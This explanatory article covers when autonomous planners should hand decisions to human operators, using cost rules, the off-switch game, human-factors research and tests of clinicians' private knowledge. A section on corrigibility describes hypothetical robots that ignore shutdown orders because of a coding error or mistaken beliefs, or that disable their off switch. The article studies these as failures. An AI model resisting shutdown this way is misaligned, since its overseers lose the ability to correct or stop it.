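# When an AI planner should hand control to human operators, and what operators know that it does not

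## What it means for a planner to hand over control

An autonomous planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal and can carry them out without a person approving each one. Such planners route delivery vans, drive cars and edit computer code. Most work under an operator, a person who can answer the planner's questions, correct it or replace it while it runs. Because no planner makes every decision well, designers have to settle when a planner should stop and leave a decision to the operator.

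Researchers who build software agents have studied when to hand control to a person since the 1990s, under the name "adjustable autonomy". *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the problem as a conflict between two goals. The planner should pass a decision to a person whenever that person would make a better one. But each interruption burdens the person, who may be unable to reach a decision or communicate it, so the planner should also interrupt as rarely as it can.

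*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a software assistant that has access to a person's calendar and email and organises her busy week. The assistant is the planner and its user is the operator. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment without asking her, but not to cancel an important meeting. Suppose, then, that its designers give it the rule "pass on any change that cancels a meeting with a client". A rule like this, which determines when a decision goes from planner to operator, is a transfer condition. When the rule applies and the assistant leaves the choice to her, that is a handover. If she instead notices the assistant rearranging the wrong afternoon and does the job herself, that is a takeover, because she started the transfer. What the assistant does if she doesn't answer,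 perhaps because she is on a plane, is its fallback. For example, it might leave every entry in place and send no messages.

Definitions of "fallback" vary. According to CCAM Taxonomy's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), the ISO vocabulary for automated driving includes both a person's response and the vehicle's own move to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on a clear shoulder. A narrower definition that excludes the person's response is more useful for comparing systems, because a designer needs separate plans for when the operator responds and when they don't.

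Transfer conditions also differ in what they measure. Scerri and colleagues found four kinds in earlier work: the planner hands over control when the expected benefit of doing so is higher than that of deciding alone, when it is very uncertain, when a mistake could do significant harm, or when it is unable to make the decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent escalate if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds what it may spend on its own. Such a rule is easy to write and audit, but it includes nothing about the operator, so a planner following it will sometimes pass a decision to a person who is no more likely to get it right.

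### Asking, seeking approval and giving up control

A planner can message an operator without handing over control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes how a hypothetical agent would write the same report, on the economic impact of generative AI, at several levels of autonomy. At one level the agent asks the user what she wants from the report. At a higher level it chooses a bullet-pointed format itself and asks her to confirm.

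When a planner asks an operator a question, it gains information and still makes the decision itself. When it asks for approval, the operator can veto a choice the planner has already made. Handing over control goes further than either, because the operator makes the decision and often carries it out, while the planner waits or turns to other work.

These arrangements fail in different ways. When a planner asks a question, it learns only about what its designers or its own reasoning led it to ask. When it seeks approval, a disengaged user may agree to things she has not read, which Feng and colleagues call rubber-stamping. A full transfer of control can fail because nobody takes over. Scerri and colleagues point out that a planner that transfers control by email may not know whether the user read the message. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, calls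 for an explicit record of who controlled the machine, when that changed and whether the recipient assumed control. Without this record, each side may expect the other to act.

A planner that constantly asks its user for input can still be hard to take over from. At the level where Feng and colleagues describe the user as a consultant, she can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over the work herself. The conditions for transferring control can also differ by direction. Under the switching rule in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can take control without the robot's agreement, but control returns to the robot only when both agree.

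### What the operator knows

A handover is worthwhile only if the operator has something the planner lacks. Operator-held information is anything relevant to the decision that the operator knows and the planner either cannot get from its inputs or cannot use reliably. There are four kinds, and a better database would help a lot with some and hardly at all with others.

The simplest kind of knowledge that operators have and a planner lacks is a fact that nobody recorded. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispatcher who asks for the day's delivery routes but does not mention that one driver must be back by 10:00. If the planner gives that driver a longer route, the plan cannot work. One line in the records would have prevented the problem. In the paper's tests, when four language models had to find such facts by asking, their first plans were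 unworkable on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start.

Skilled judgement is hard to write down. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in industrial plants, where a common task is to move a process from one steady level to another. She wrote that experienced operators make very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. The skill is in knowing how much to adjust and when. Operators' knowledge of how a process behaves, she argued, also develops only through use and feedback, and people taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will understand and remember little of it. If people cannot pass a skill to one another in words, they will have trouble writing it into a planner. However, a system that learns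 from recordings of expert operators might pick up part of the skill without anyone stating it.

A planner may also lack information about aims and priorities. The calendar assistant has to tell a lasting preference from a temporary constraint, and to notice when its user's priorities change. Sometimes the operator hasn't stated an aim. In Tang and colleagues' tasks, 9% of the hidden items change the plan's objective, and a solver can use them like any other entry once the operator has mentioned them. The problem is different when a user hasn't ranked her aims until she faces the choice, or when several people share the decision and have good reasons to rank things differently. Few published design requirements cover any of this. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collected 361 requirements from standards and papers. It classed 35 as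 showing the robot's status to the human and 5 as passing information from the human to the robot. One of those 5 is that users be able to enter informal priorities and change them.

The authority to accept a risk differs from the rest of the group because it is not knowledge in the ordinary sense. Under one ISO requirement in the same collection, a robot may resume after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. The robot must wait for a technician even though its sensors may well detect an empty workspace more reliably than the technician's glance does. An operator can delegate authority in advance, as with a spending limit, but decisions beyond that limit remain hers, however well the planner predicts them.

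The driver's return time is simply missing from the planner's inputs, and a good question or a better record can supply it without a transfer of control. Practised judgement, unsettled priorities and authority are hard to put into a model, and they are the main reasons for a real handover. The division between these two groups can change. Once a user states a priority, it becomes another input, and testing may show that an operator's supposed judgement adds nothing.

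### The basic cost rule

Let p be the chance that the planner gets a decision wrong, q the chance that the operator does, and L the loss from an error. Let c be the cost of the operator's time and d the cost of the delay, in the same units as L. A planner that keeps the decision faces an expected loss of pL. If it hands over, the expected total is c + d + qL. It should hand over when

pL > c + d + qL.

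Dividing by L gives p − q > (c + d)/L, which means the operator's advantage in accuracy has to exceed the burden of consulting as a share of what is at stake.

As a purely illustrative example, suppose p = 0.10, L = 1000, c = 20 and d = 15. The expected loss is then 100 if the planner keeps the decision. If it hands over to an operator who errs at q = 0.04, the expected loss is 20 + 15 + 40 = 75, so it should hand over. At q = 0.08, the expected loss from handing over is 115, so the planner should keep the decision even though the operator is still more accurate. The two options are equal at q = 0.065. Lower stakes can also make keeping the decision better. With q = 0.04 and L = 500, the expected loss is 50 if the planner keeps the decision and 55 if it hands over.

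*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the simpler case in which the human is never wrong. An agent should then escalate whenever its confidence in its own answer is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If consulting costs 35 in all and an error costs 1000, the threshold is 96.5%. With an operator error rate of q = 0.04, it drops to 92.5%, and at q = 0.08 it is 88.5%. A designer who treats the operator as infallible will therefore build a planner that hands over too often. The paper also proves that systematic bias in the agent's confidence raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more, so the rule depends on how accurately the planner estimates p.

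*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior language-model agent that can pass a task up to a senior one. It refines the decision by also counting the resources the junior would still need to finish alone. Early in a task that amount is large, which favours escalating.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, add that p can change in the middle of a task. In logs from coding agents, statistical models that included the history of earlier errors predicted later errors better than models without it. The test was small, with 52 errors in 78 held-out sessions, and they call it exploratory, but it suggests that a recent mistake is a reason to hand over. They frame the whole decision around a "costly but reliable human controller", and the assumption that the human is reliable needs more scrutiny than the cost.

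### Why the operator's error rate is not fixed

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks where machines handled normal running and people handled the rest. She observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate. So people get the hardest moments, and they get the least practice for them because the machine does everything else.

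Manual skill deteriorates without use. A formerly expert operator who has been watching an automated process may have only a beginner's skill when taking over. The operator may make the process oscillate, then be unable to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effect of a clumsy correction. Something has probably already gone wrong before the handover, so the job demands more skill than usual.

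Operators also lose awareness of the process when automation runs it. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once on an alarm has no time to do this and decides on minimal information. Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have lost track of the situation because automation has been handling it. The out-of-the-loop problem is the drop in performance when the automation fails and these operators have to act.

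Telling operators to watch more closely does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by correcting for the drift until it is beyond control. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her related point that people who lack the skill to run the process would not know what to look for while monitoring it.

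Her short paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't estimate how much q rises. Some of those studies suggest that automation can instead lower q by taking work off the operator. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. In another, pilots on autopilot planned less deeply when the trouble was in the environment but more deeply when the emergency was in the aircraft, presumably because they were free to think. Designers have to find out which effect is larger in their own system.

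The terms of the cost rule therefore depend on one another. Suppose a hurried operator has an error rate of q = 0.08, and that raising the delay cost from 15 to 30 gives the operator enough time to bring q down to 0.04. The cost of handing over then falls from 115 to 90, which is enough to make the handover worthwhile. Experiments with drivers have measured how much time people need to take over. A good briefing also lowers q. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what it should contain, including the current state, the hazard, the available actions and the time left to respond. When a failure unfolds within seconds, the planner cannot give the operator more time. For such failures, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, and said that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

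The condition that triggers a handover also affects how reliable the operator is, because it determines how often handovers happen. Operators get out of practice when handovers are rare, which is why Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. When handovers are frequent, operators may start approving requests without checking them, so some designers set an attention budget, which caps how often the planner may call on the operator.

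### Missed and needless handovers

Every transfer condition can go wrong in two ways. In a missed handover, the planner keeps control when it should have passed it on. In a needless handover, the planner passes on a decision it would have made correctly. Making the planner quicker to hand over reduces missed handovers but adds needless ones.

Needless handovers and missed ones rarely deserve equal weight, so a raw count of mistakes can mislead. Take a hundred decisions like the worked example, with q = 0.04. A planner that keeps them all makes ten errors on average, at a cost of 10,000. If it hands them all over, the operator makes four errors, which cost 4,000, and the consultations cost 3,500, for a total of 7,500. Handing them all over is better, even though ninety of the handovers are needless. A planner that could identify the ten decisions it was going to get wrong would need only ten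 consultations and would miss none, so estimating its chance of error more accurately in each case can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

Needless handovers are also hard to count, because once the operator decides, nobody sees what the planner would have done. To count them, an evaluator has to record the planner's intended choice before the operator answers. People discover missed handovers only when they notice a bad outcome, and they must then judge separately whether the operator would have done better.

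## The off-switch game and the value of a person's private knowledge

The basic cost rule takes the operator's advantage in accuracy as given. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of one possible source of that advantage, which is that the operator knows how much an action is worth to her and the planner does not. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) devised it in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. They were concerned that a robot with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The same reasoning applies to any planner that can either go ahead or leave a decision to its operator.

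The robot is considering a single action, whose value to the person is U. U is positive if she would want the action done and negative if she would not. She knows U but cannot state her preferences completely, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot aims for the best result for her.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once without giving the human a chance to intervene, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, which hands the decision to the human. She then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

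### Why deferring to a rational person is never worse

A robot can expect E[U], the average of U over everything it thinks possible, if it acts at once, and 0 if it switches itself off. So the best it can expect without the person's help is max(E[U], 0).

If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is the larger of U and 0. The robot doesn't know the result beforehand, so its expected result from waiting is E[max(U, 0)].

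Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0. Therefore

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting for the person's decision is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, because she will sometimes overrule what it would have done alone.

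Suppose the robot gives a 70% chance to U = 10 and a 30% chance to U = −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 7, because she allows the action if U = 10 and blocks it if U = −20. The difference of 6 is the expected loss that she prevents. If the robot is 99% sure that U = 10, acting has an expected value of 9.7 and waiting 9.9. Waiting is better by only 0.2, and the game does not include her time or the delay. Under the basic cost rule, a robot this confident should act without waiting if those two together would reduce the value of waiting by more than 0.2.

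The robot benefits from waiting only because her answer is linked to U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth half of E[U], or 0.5 in the 70% example, which is less than the robot gets by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The person's choice is information about U, and the robot gets it only by letting her choose.

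### What happens when the person errs or the robot is certain

Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever U is. In the 70% example, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting if she errs less than about 46% of the time. In the 99% example, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, which is better than acting only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. So a confident robot should defer only to a very reliable person. A robot that is certain that U = 10 should not defer to anyone who might be wrong, because her answer can only make things worse.

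Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not diagnose a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

Their own model of error is more realistic than a fixed rate, because the person errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the robot's best option alone is

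σ²r − |μ|k.

Here r is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with U, and k is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty is a reason to wait only to the extent that her choices respond to U. With the toddler, both σ² and r are close to zero.

Later work reached similar conclusions under looser assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the problem as a signalling game and also finds that deferring to an error-prone person is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty.

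Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so designers should not simply make robots very uncertain. Extra uncertainty makes a robot more likely to defer but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

### When the robot also knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows U and everything the robot knows. Many planners, however, have read files or sensor data that their operators have not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each side its own observations. Its main result is that the best strategy for the pair sometimes has the robot act without deferring, even though both want the same outcome and the person is perfectly rational.

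Their example is a software assistant that helps a person delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on one version only. It is equally likely to be legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

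| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she has to judge without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running it is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she agrees. Each version is equally likely, so the pair's expected payoff is 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks her first only when it has modern code. The four equally likely outcomes are then +3, −1, +5 and 0, where the 0 comes from her refusing modern code on version 1.0. The average is 7/4, and no other pair of strategies matches it. Asking her about legacy code would be harmful, because she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, and agree to it on version 2.0, where it fails.

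If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she will choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision with no loss. An assistant that already knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to her.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait for her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person at first sees only whether her version number begins with a 1 or a 2, and the assistant does best by always waiting. When she can see the full number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now waits only when it has one of its two types of code. The pair can now run the code in every case except the one that would lose them 5, but this requires the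 assistant to run the other type without asking. In another example, adding a single message that the assistant can send changes its policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

A designer therefore can't assume that the planner will hand over control more often when the operator is better informed. It may do so less often, and the outcome may still be better. These examples are constructed, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

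### The warehouse robot that does not ask

In the file example, a request is informative even without an explanation. If the person knows that the assistant asks only when it has modern code, she can infer from a request that it has modern code. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses what happens when the operator doesn't make this inference.

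Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI agent decides whether to act or ask and a human decides whether to trust or oversee it. Tong adds private knowledge. Only the operator knows how much she values each outcome, and only the robot knows whether its proposed action is safe.

A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf with a fast, long-reach grasp. Its cameras and force sensors have detected a partly collapsed shelf bracket, which the operator can't see from the floor. She has no background in robotics, but she does see the results of each grasp and knows what they are worth to her:

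| Result | Chance if the bracket is damaged | Chance if the shelf is sound | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | 70% | 0% | −1000 |
| Item drops | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal pick | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Pick is 30% faster | 0% | 80% | +500 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0% | 15% | +200 |

With a damaged bracket, the expected value of the grasp is 0.70 × (−1000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840. With a sound shelf it is 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430. Before any message from the robot, the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30. For her, the grasp has an expected value of

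0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49.

This is positive, so she would let it go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/1270, or about 0.34.

Now suppose the robot can ask her to review the grasp, at a penalty of 100, and that she treats such requests as routine. Being asked doesn't change her estimate of 0.30, so she would still trust the robot. The robot can predict that asking would raise the expected loss from 840 to 940 without preventing any harm, so it doesn't ask, and the harmful grasp goes ahead. She would have stopped it if she had known about the bracket, as the robot did.

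The repair is an understanding between them that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A request then raises her estimate from 0.30 to 1, the grasp is worth −840 to her, and she stops it. To work out what this is worth to the team, Tong also counts the robot's uncertainty about her. It gives a probability of 0.5 to her having the values in the table, and 0.5 to her being someone who would not lose from the grasp even with a damaged bracket and would let it proceed. Compared with never asking, the average gain per proposal is

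0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

The robot should ask about a hazard whenever the chance that the operator would want to stop the grasp is above 100/840, or about 0.12. Her initial estimate of 0.30 does not affect this threshold. If hazards are rarer, the arrangement is worth less overall, but the robot should still ask when it finds one.

Tong assumes that the robot recognises hazards perfectly, but the effect of false alarms can be calculated from the same payoffs. A request about a sound shelf reduces the payoff by 100, and half the time it also makes the operator stop a grasp worth 430, for an average loss of 315. If the robot raised false alarms on 20% of sound shelves, the gain would fall from 96 to about 52, and at 44% it would be gone. A robot that asked about every grasp would gain nothing, because its requests would not tell the operator which shelves were hazardous and she would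 go on trusting it. This is a reason to limit requests even if the operator never tires of them.

Tong's robot can only ask or stay silent. In a real warehouse, it could message the operator that the bracket has partly collapsed, which would make a prior understanding about requests less important. The operator would still have to believe the message and see why it matters.

Operators may also learn from experience. If the hazard persists and the robot keeps making the same grasp, each attempt has a 90% chance of toppling a stack or dropping an item, neither of which ever happens with a sound shelf. The operator would soon find out about the hazard, but only through an accident. Alternatively, the robot could ask even though she will ignore the request this time, so that she takes the next one seriously. Tong shows that this beats never asking if the chance that she would want to stop the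 grasp exceeds a somewhat higher threshold, 0.12 divided by the weight the team gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Tong does not work out the best policy over many rounds, or whether asking early is better than letting her learn from accidents.

Operators may not draw the right inference unprompted. Garber and colleagues cite experiments on strategic games in which people who could not coordinate beforehand thought only one or two steps ahead about the other player. They also find that giving a person more information can lower the payoff if that person ignores what the robot's decision to wait reveals. Training operators in what a request means may therefore be as important as the rule that triggers it.

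### Shared goals, correct beliefs and sound judgement

All these results assume that the robot is trying to maximise the person's payoff. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error breaks that assumption. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals by interacting with her. In Carey's example, a cautious action is worth 1 to the person, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only she knows which. In 10% of cases, the robot's code has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54.

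The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. It treats her order to shut down as evidence about which of the two values is correct, but it prefers the risky action under both. The true value is −50 in half of these cases, or 5% of the total, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, and she expects to lose overall whatever orders she gives.

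If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order, her expected payoff is 0.9, because she gets 1 from a sound robot and stops a faulty one at 0. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order works. Even so, Carey's example is a good argument for conditions for transferring control that do not depend on the planner's estimate of what its operator wants. A spending limit, for example, still works when that estimate is wrong, provided the planner can't get around it.

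Mistaken beliefs can do the same damage as a mistaken goal. A robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) disobeys even the first order it receives if none of the preferences it considers possible would make that order the best one. Observing the person may not correct the mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rationally she pursues it from her behaviour alone. If she stops the robot, she may have seen a problem or made an error, and the designer has to assume something about her reliability before the robot can tell which. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a robot might not value learning, and then the prospect of finding out U would give it no reason to wait.

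Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person's choice. But a robot may have other ways to get the same information, in which case it might disable the switch, find out what it needs and then decide for itself.

The operator must be able to judge what the robot proposes. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to plans with many steps, which people find much harder to evaluate than a single action. Breaking a plan into small steps makes each judgement easier, but it also means the robot has to ask more often, and a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

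Whether the robot should obey a shutdown order also depends on which answers she can give. Suppose she responds to a bad proposal in the first of 100 rounds by telling the robot to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but another might be good in the remaining 99 rounds, so it does best to stay on and propose something else. Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving her a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the robot's work. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the robot has no reason to stay on.

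In the games, the person has private knowledge by assumption. In a real workplace, a designer has to test whether the operator's decisions contain any information that the planner lacks.

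## Testing whether doctors know something the algorithm does not

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about whether experts or formulas are better at forecasting what people will do. It contains the standard example of a person knowing something relevant that a formula leaves out. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because people like him usually do, but he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, and anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

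The broken-leg example supports letting people overrule an algorithm only when they know a decisive fact that it lacks. The general record of expert judgement is poor. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface that Meehl wrote in 1996, by which time 136 studies had compared experts' informal judgement with statistical prediction. At most 5% of them found the experts more accurate.

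Overriding a yes-or-no prediction corrects an error if the formula was wrong and creates one if it was right. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases a person overrides. Suppose the formula is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who overrides it at random will create an error nine times out of ten. To reduce errors, she must pick cases where the formula is wrong more than five times as often as usual.

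### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail hearings offer a good test of whether people know something an algorithm does not. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. The comparison is difficult because if a judge jailed someone the algorithm would have released, nobody knows what that person would have done. The researchers partly addressed this by using the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by about a quarter without jailing more people.

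An average like this could still hide some good exceptions among many poor decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore studied the exceptions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could depart from it. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she predicts it very well, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, the benchmark would be the 70% the algorithm ranked as safest. A judge will beat this benchmark if she has useful private information, but will only match it if she departs from the recommendations just because she prefers to release more people.

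Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. So some judges have useful private information, but a judge's belief that a case is exceptional is weak evidence that it is.

### How the swap test works

A person may know something an algorithm does not and still predict less accurately, so comparing their accuracy can't settle whether the person has extra information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an outcome that is the sum of two quantities, X and U. X is in the records, but only the expert can see U. The algorithm uses X as its prediction of the outcome. The expert considers both quantities but uses only their signs, adding 1 for each that is positive and subtracting 1 for each that is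 negative.

Suppose X = 10 and U = 1. The outcome is 11, the algorithm predicts 10 and the expert predicts 2. If U = −1 instead, the outcome is 9, the algorithm still predicts 10 and the expert predicts 0. The expert is much less accurate both times, but only the expert's prediction changes with U. Someone who could combine the two predictions would do better than the algorithm alone.

Their test looks for this kind of extra information without anyone having to know what U is. For a hospital, it works as follows:

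1. Match patients into pairs who are identical, or as close as possible, on everything the algorithm can read.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' actual decisions on these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient has the decision the doctor made about the other. Leave the medical outcomes as they were.
4. Count the errors again, then repeat the coin tosses many times to produce many shuffled sets of decisions.
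5. Find the share of shuffled sets that contain fewer errors than the real one, splitting ties at random.

If doctors use only the recorded facts, plus some random variation, then each decision in a matched pair was equally likely to go to either patient. Shuffling the decisions should then reduce errors about as often as it adds them. If it nearly always adds errors, the doctors must have been telling apart patients who look the same to the algorithm. The share in the last step is the test's p-value, which is roughly the probability that doctors with no extra information would have done this well by luck.

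### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors have to decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. They can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

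The study counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. It counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of the patients had one of these bad outcomes. The doctors' decisions compare with simple rules based on the score as follows:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
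|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctor chooses | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors missed almost nobody who needed to be admitted, but only by admitting many people who didn't. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught nearly as many bad outcomes with fewer admissions. A hospital that looked only at this table might conclude that the doctors add nothing.

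The swap test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, swapping the two patients' decisions made a difference in only 44. In the other pairs, both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home, and in 2 they had done the reverse. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a billion. No algorithm that reads only those nine facts could have told the two patients in a pair apart.

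The test needs a lot of data. With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The test also gives little idea of how much the doctors' extra information is worth. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, so both patients in a pair usually got the same decision, and the doctors had few chances to show that they could tell the two apart.

The test also cannot identify what the doctors knew. They may have known whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, and the patient's record may too, but a doctor can ask. If this explains most of the result, a hospital could remove much of the doctors' advantage by adding the question to its intake form.

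One weakness is that admitting a patient might itself make urgent treatment more likely, which would make the doctors look better informed than they are. Alur and colleagues point out that they could see when discharged patients came back, and that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on urgent treatment. These facts reduce the problem but do not remove it.

### Finding the cases where a doctor helps

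A transfer condition has to pick out particular patients, whereas the swap test gives one result for all of them. Testing each type of patient separately doesn't work, because there are too many types and most contain only a handful of people. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups instead. They call a group indistinguishable to a set of algorithms if none of those algorithms can predict who within the group will have the outcome. Formally, for every algorithm f in the set,

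|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within the group, where X is the recorded information, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. The patients' records may differ, but the differences are of almost no use to any of the algorithms.

After sorting patients into such groups, the analyst checks whether the doctor's opinion, Ŷ, still predicts the outcome, Y, within each one. If it does, the analyst fits a simple formula that predicts Y from Ŷ in that group. Alur and colleagues prove that the formula's mean squared error is lower than that of every algorithm in the set by at least 4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. With a covariance of 0.1 and a negligible α, the improvement is at least 0.04. If the covariance is 0, the formula gives the doctor's opinion no weight.

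They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition to detect atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung. The majority view of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were compared with the algorithms. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms predicted atelectasis in 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so they could not separate the ill from the healthy within this group. The three radiologists could do so to some extent, and correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the group's healthy patients.

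The three radiologists also missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the collapsed lungs, while the algorithms missed none. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung. The algorithms were therefore right about 106 patients, and the radiologists about 107, 97 and 107. Handing these patients to the first radiologist would remove 18 false alarms but add 17 missed cases, which would make the results worse overall if a missed case does more harm than a false alarm.

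The radiologist's opinion is still useful evidence. In this group, patients had a 79% chance of having a collapsed lung when the first radiologist reported one, and a 49% chance when she reported none. A hospital could use her opinion to decide who needs another test, without treating it as the final diagnosis.

These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from how they read the image, not from extra facts about the patient. Part of that advantage may reflect habits they share with the five radiologists who supplied the correct answers. The pattern was similar for two other lung conditions, but there was too little data to be sure about two more.

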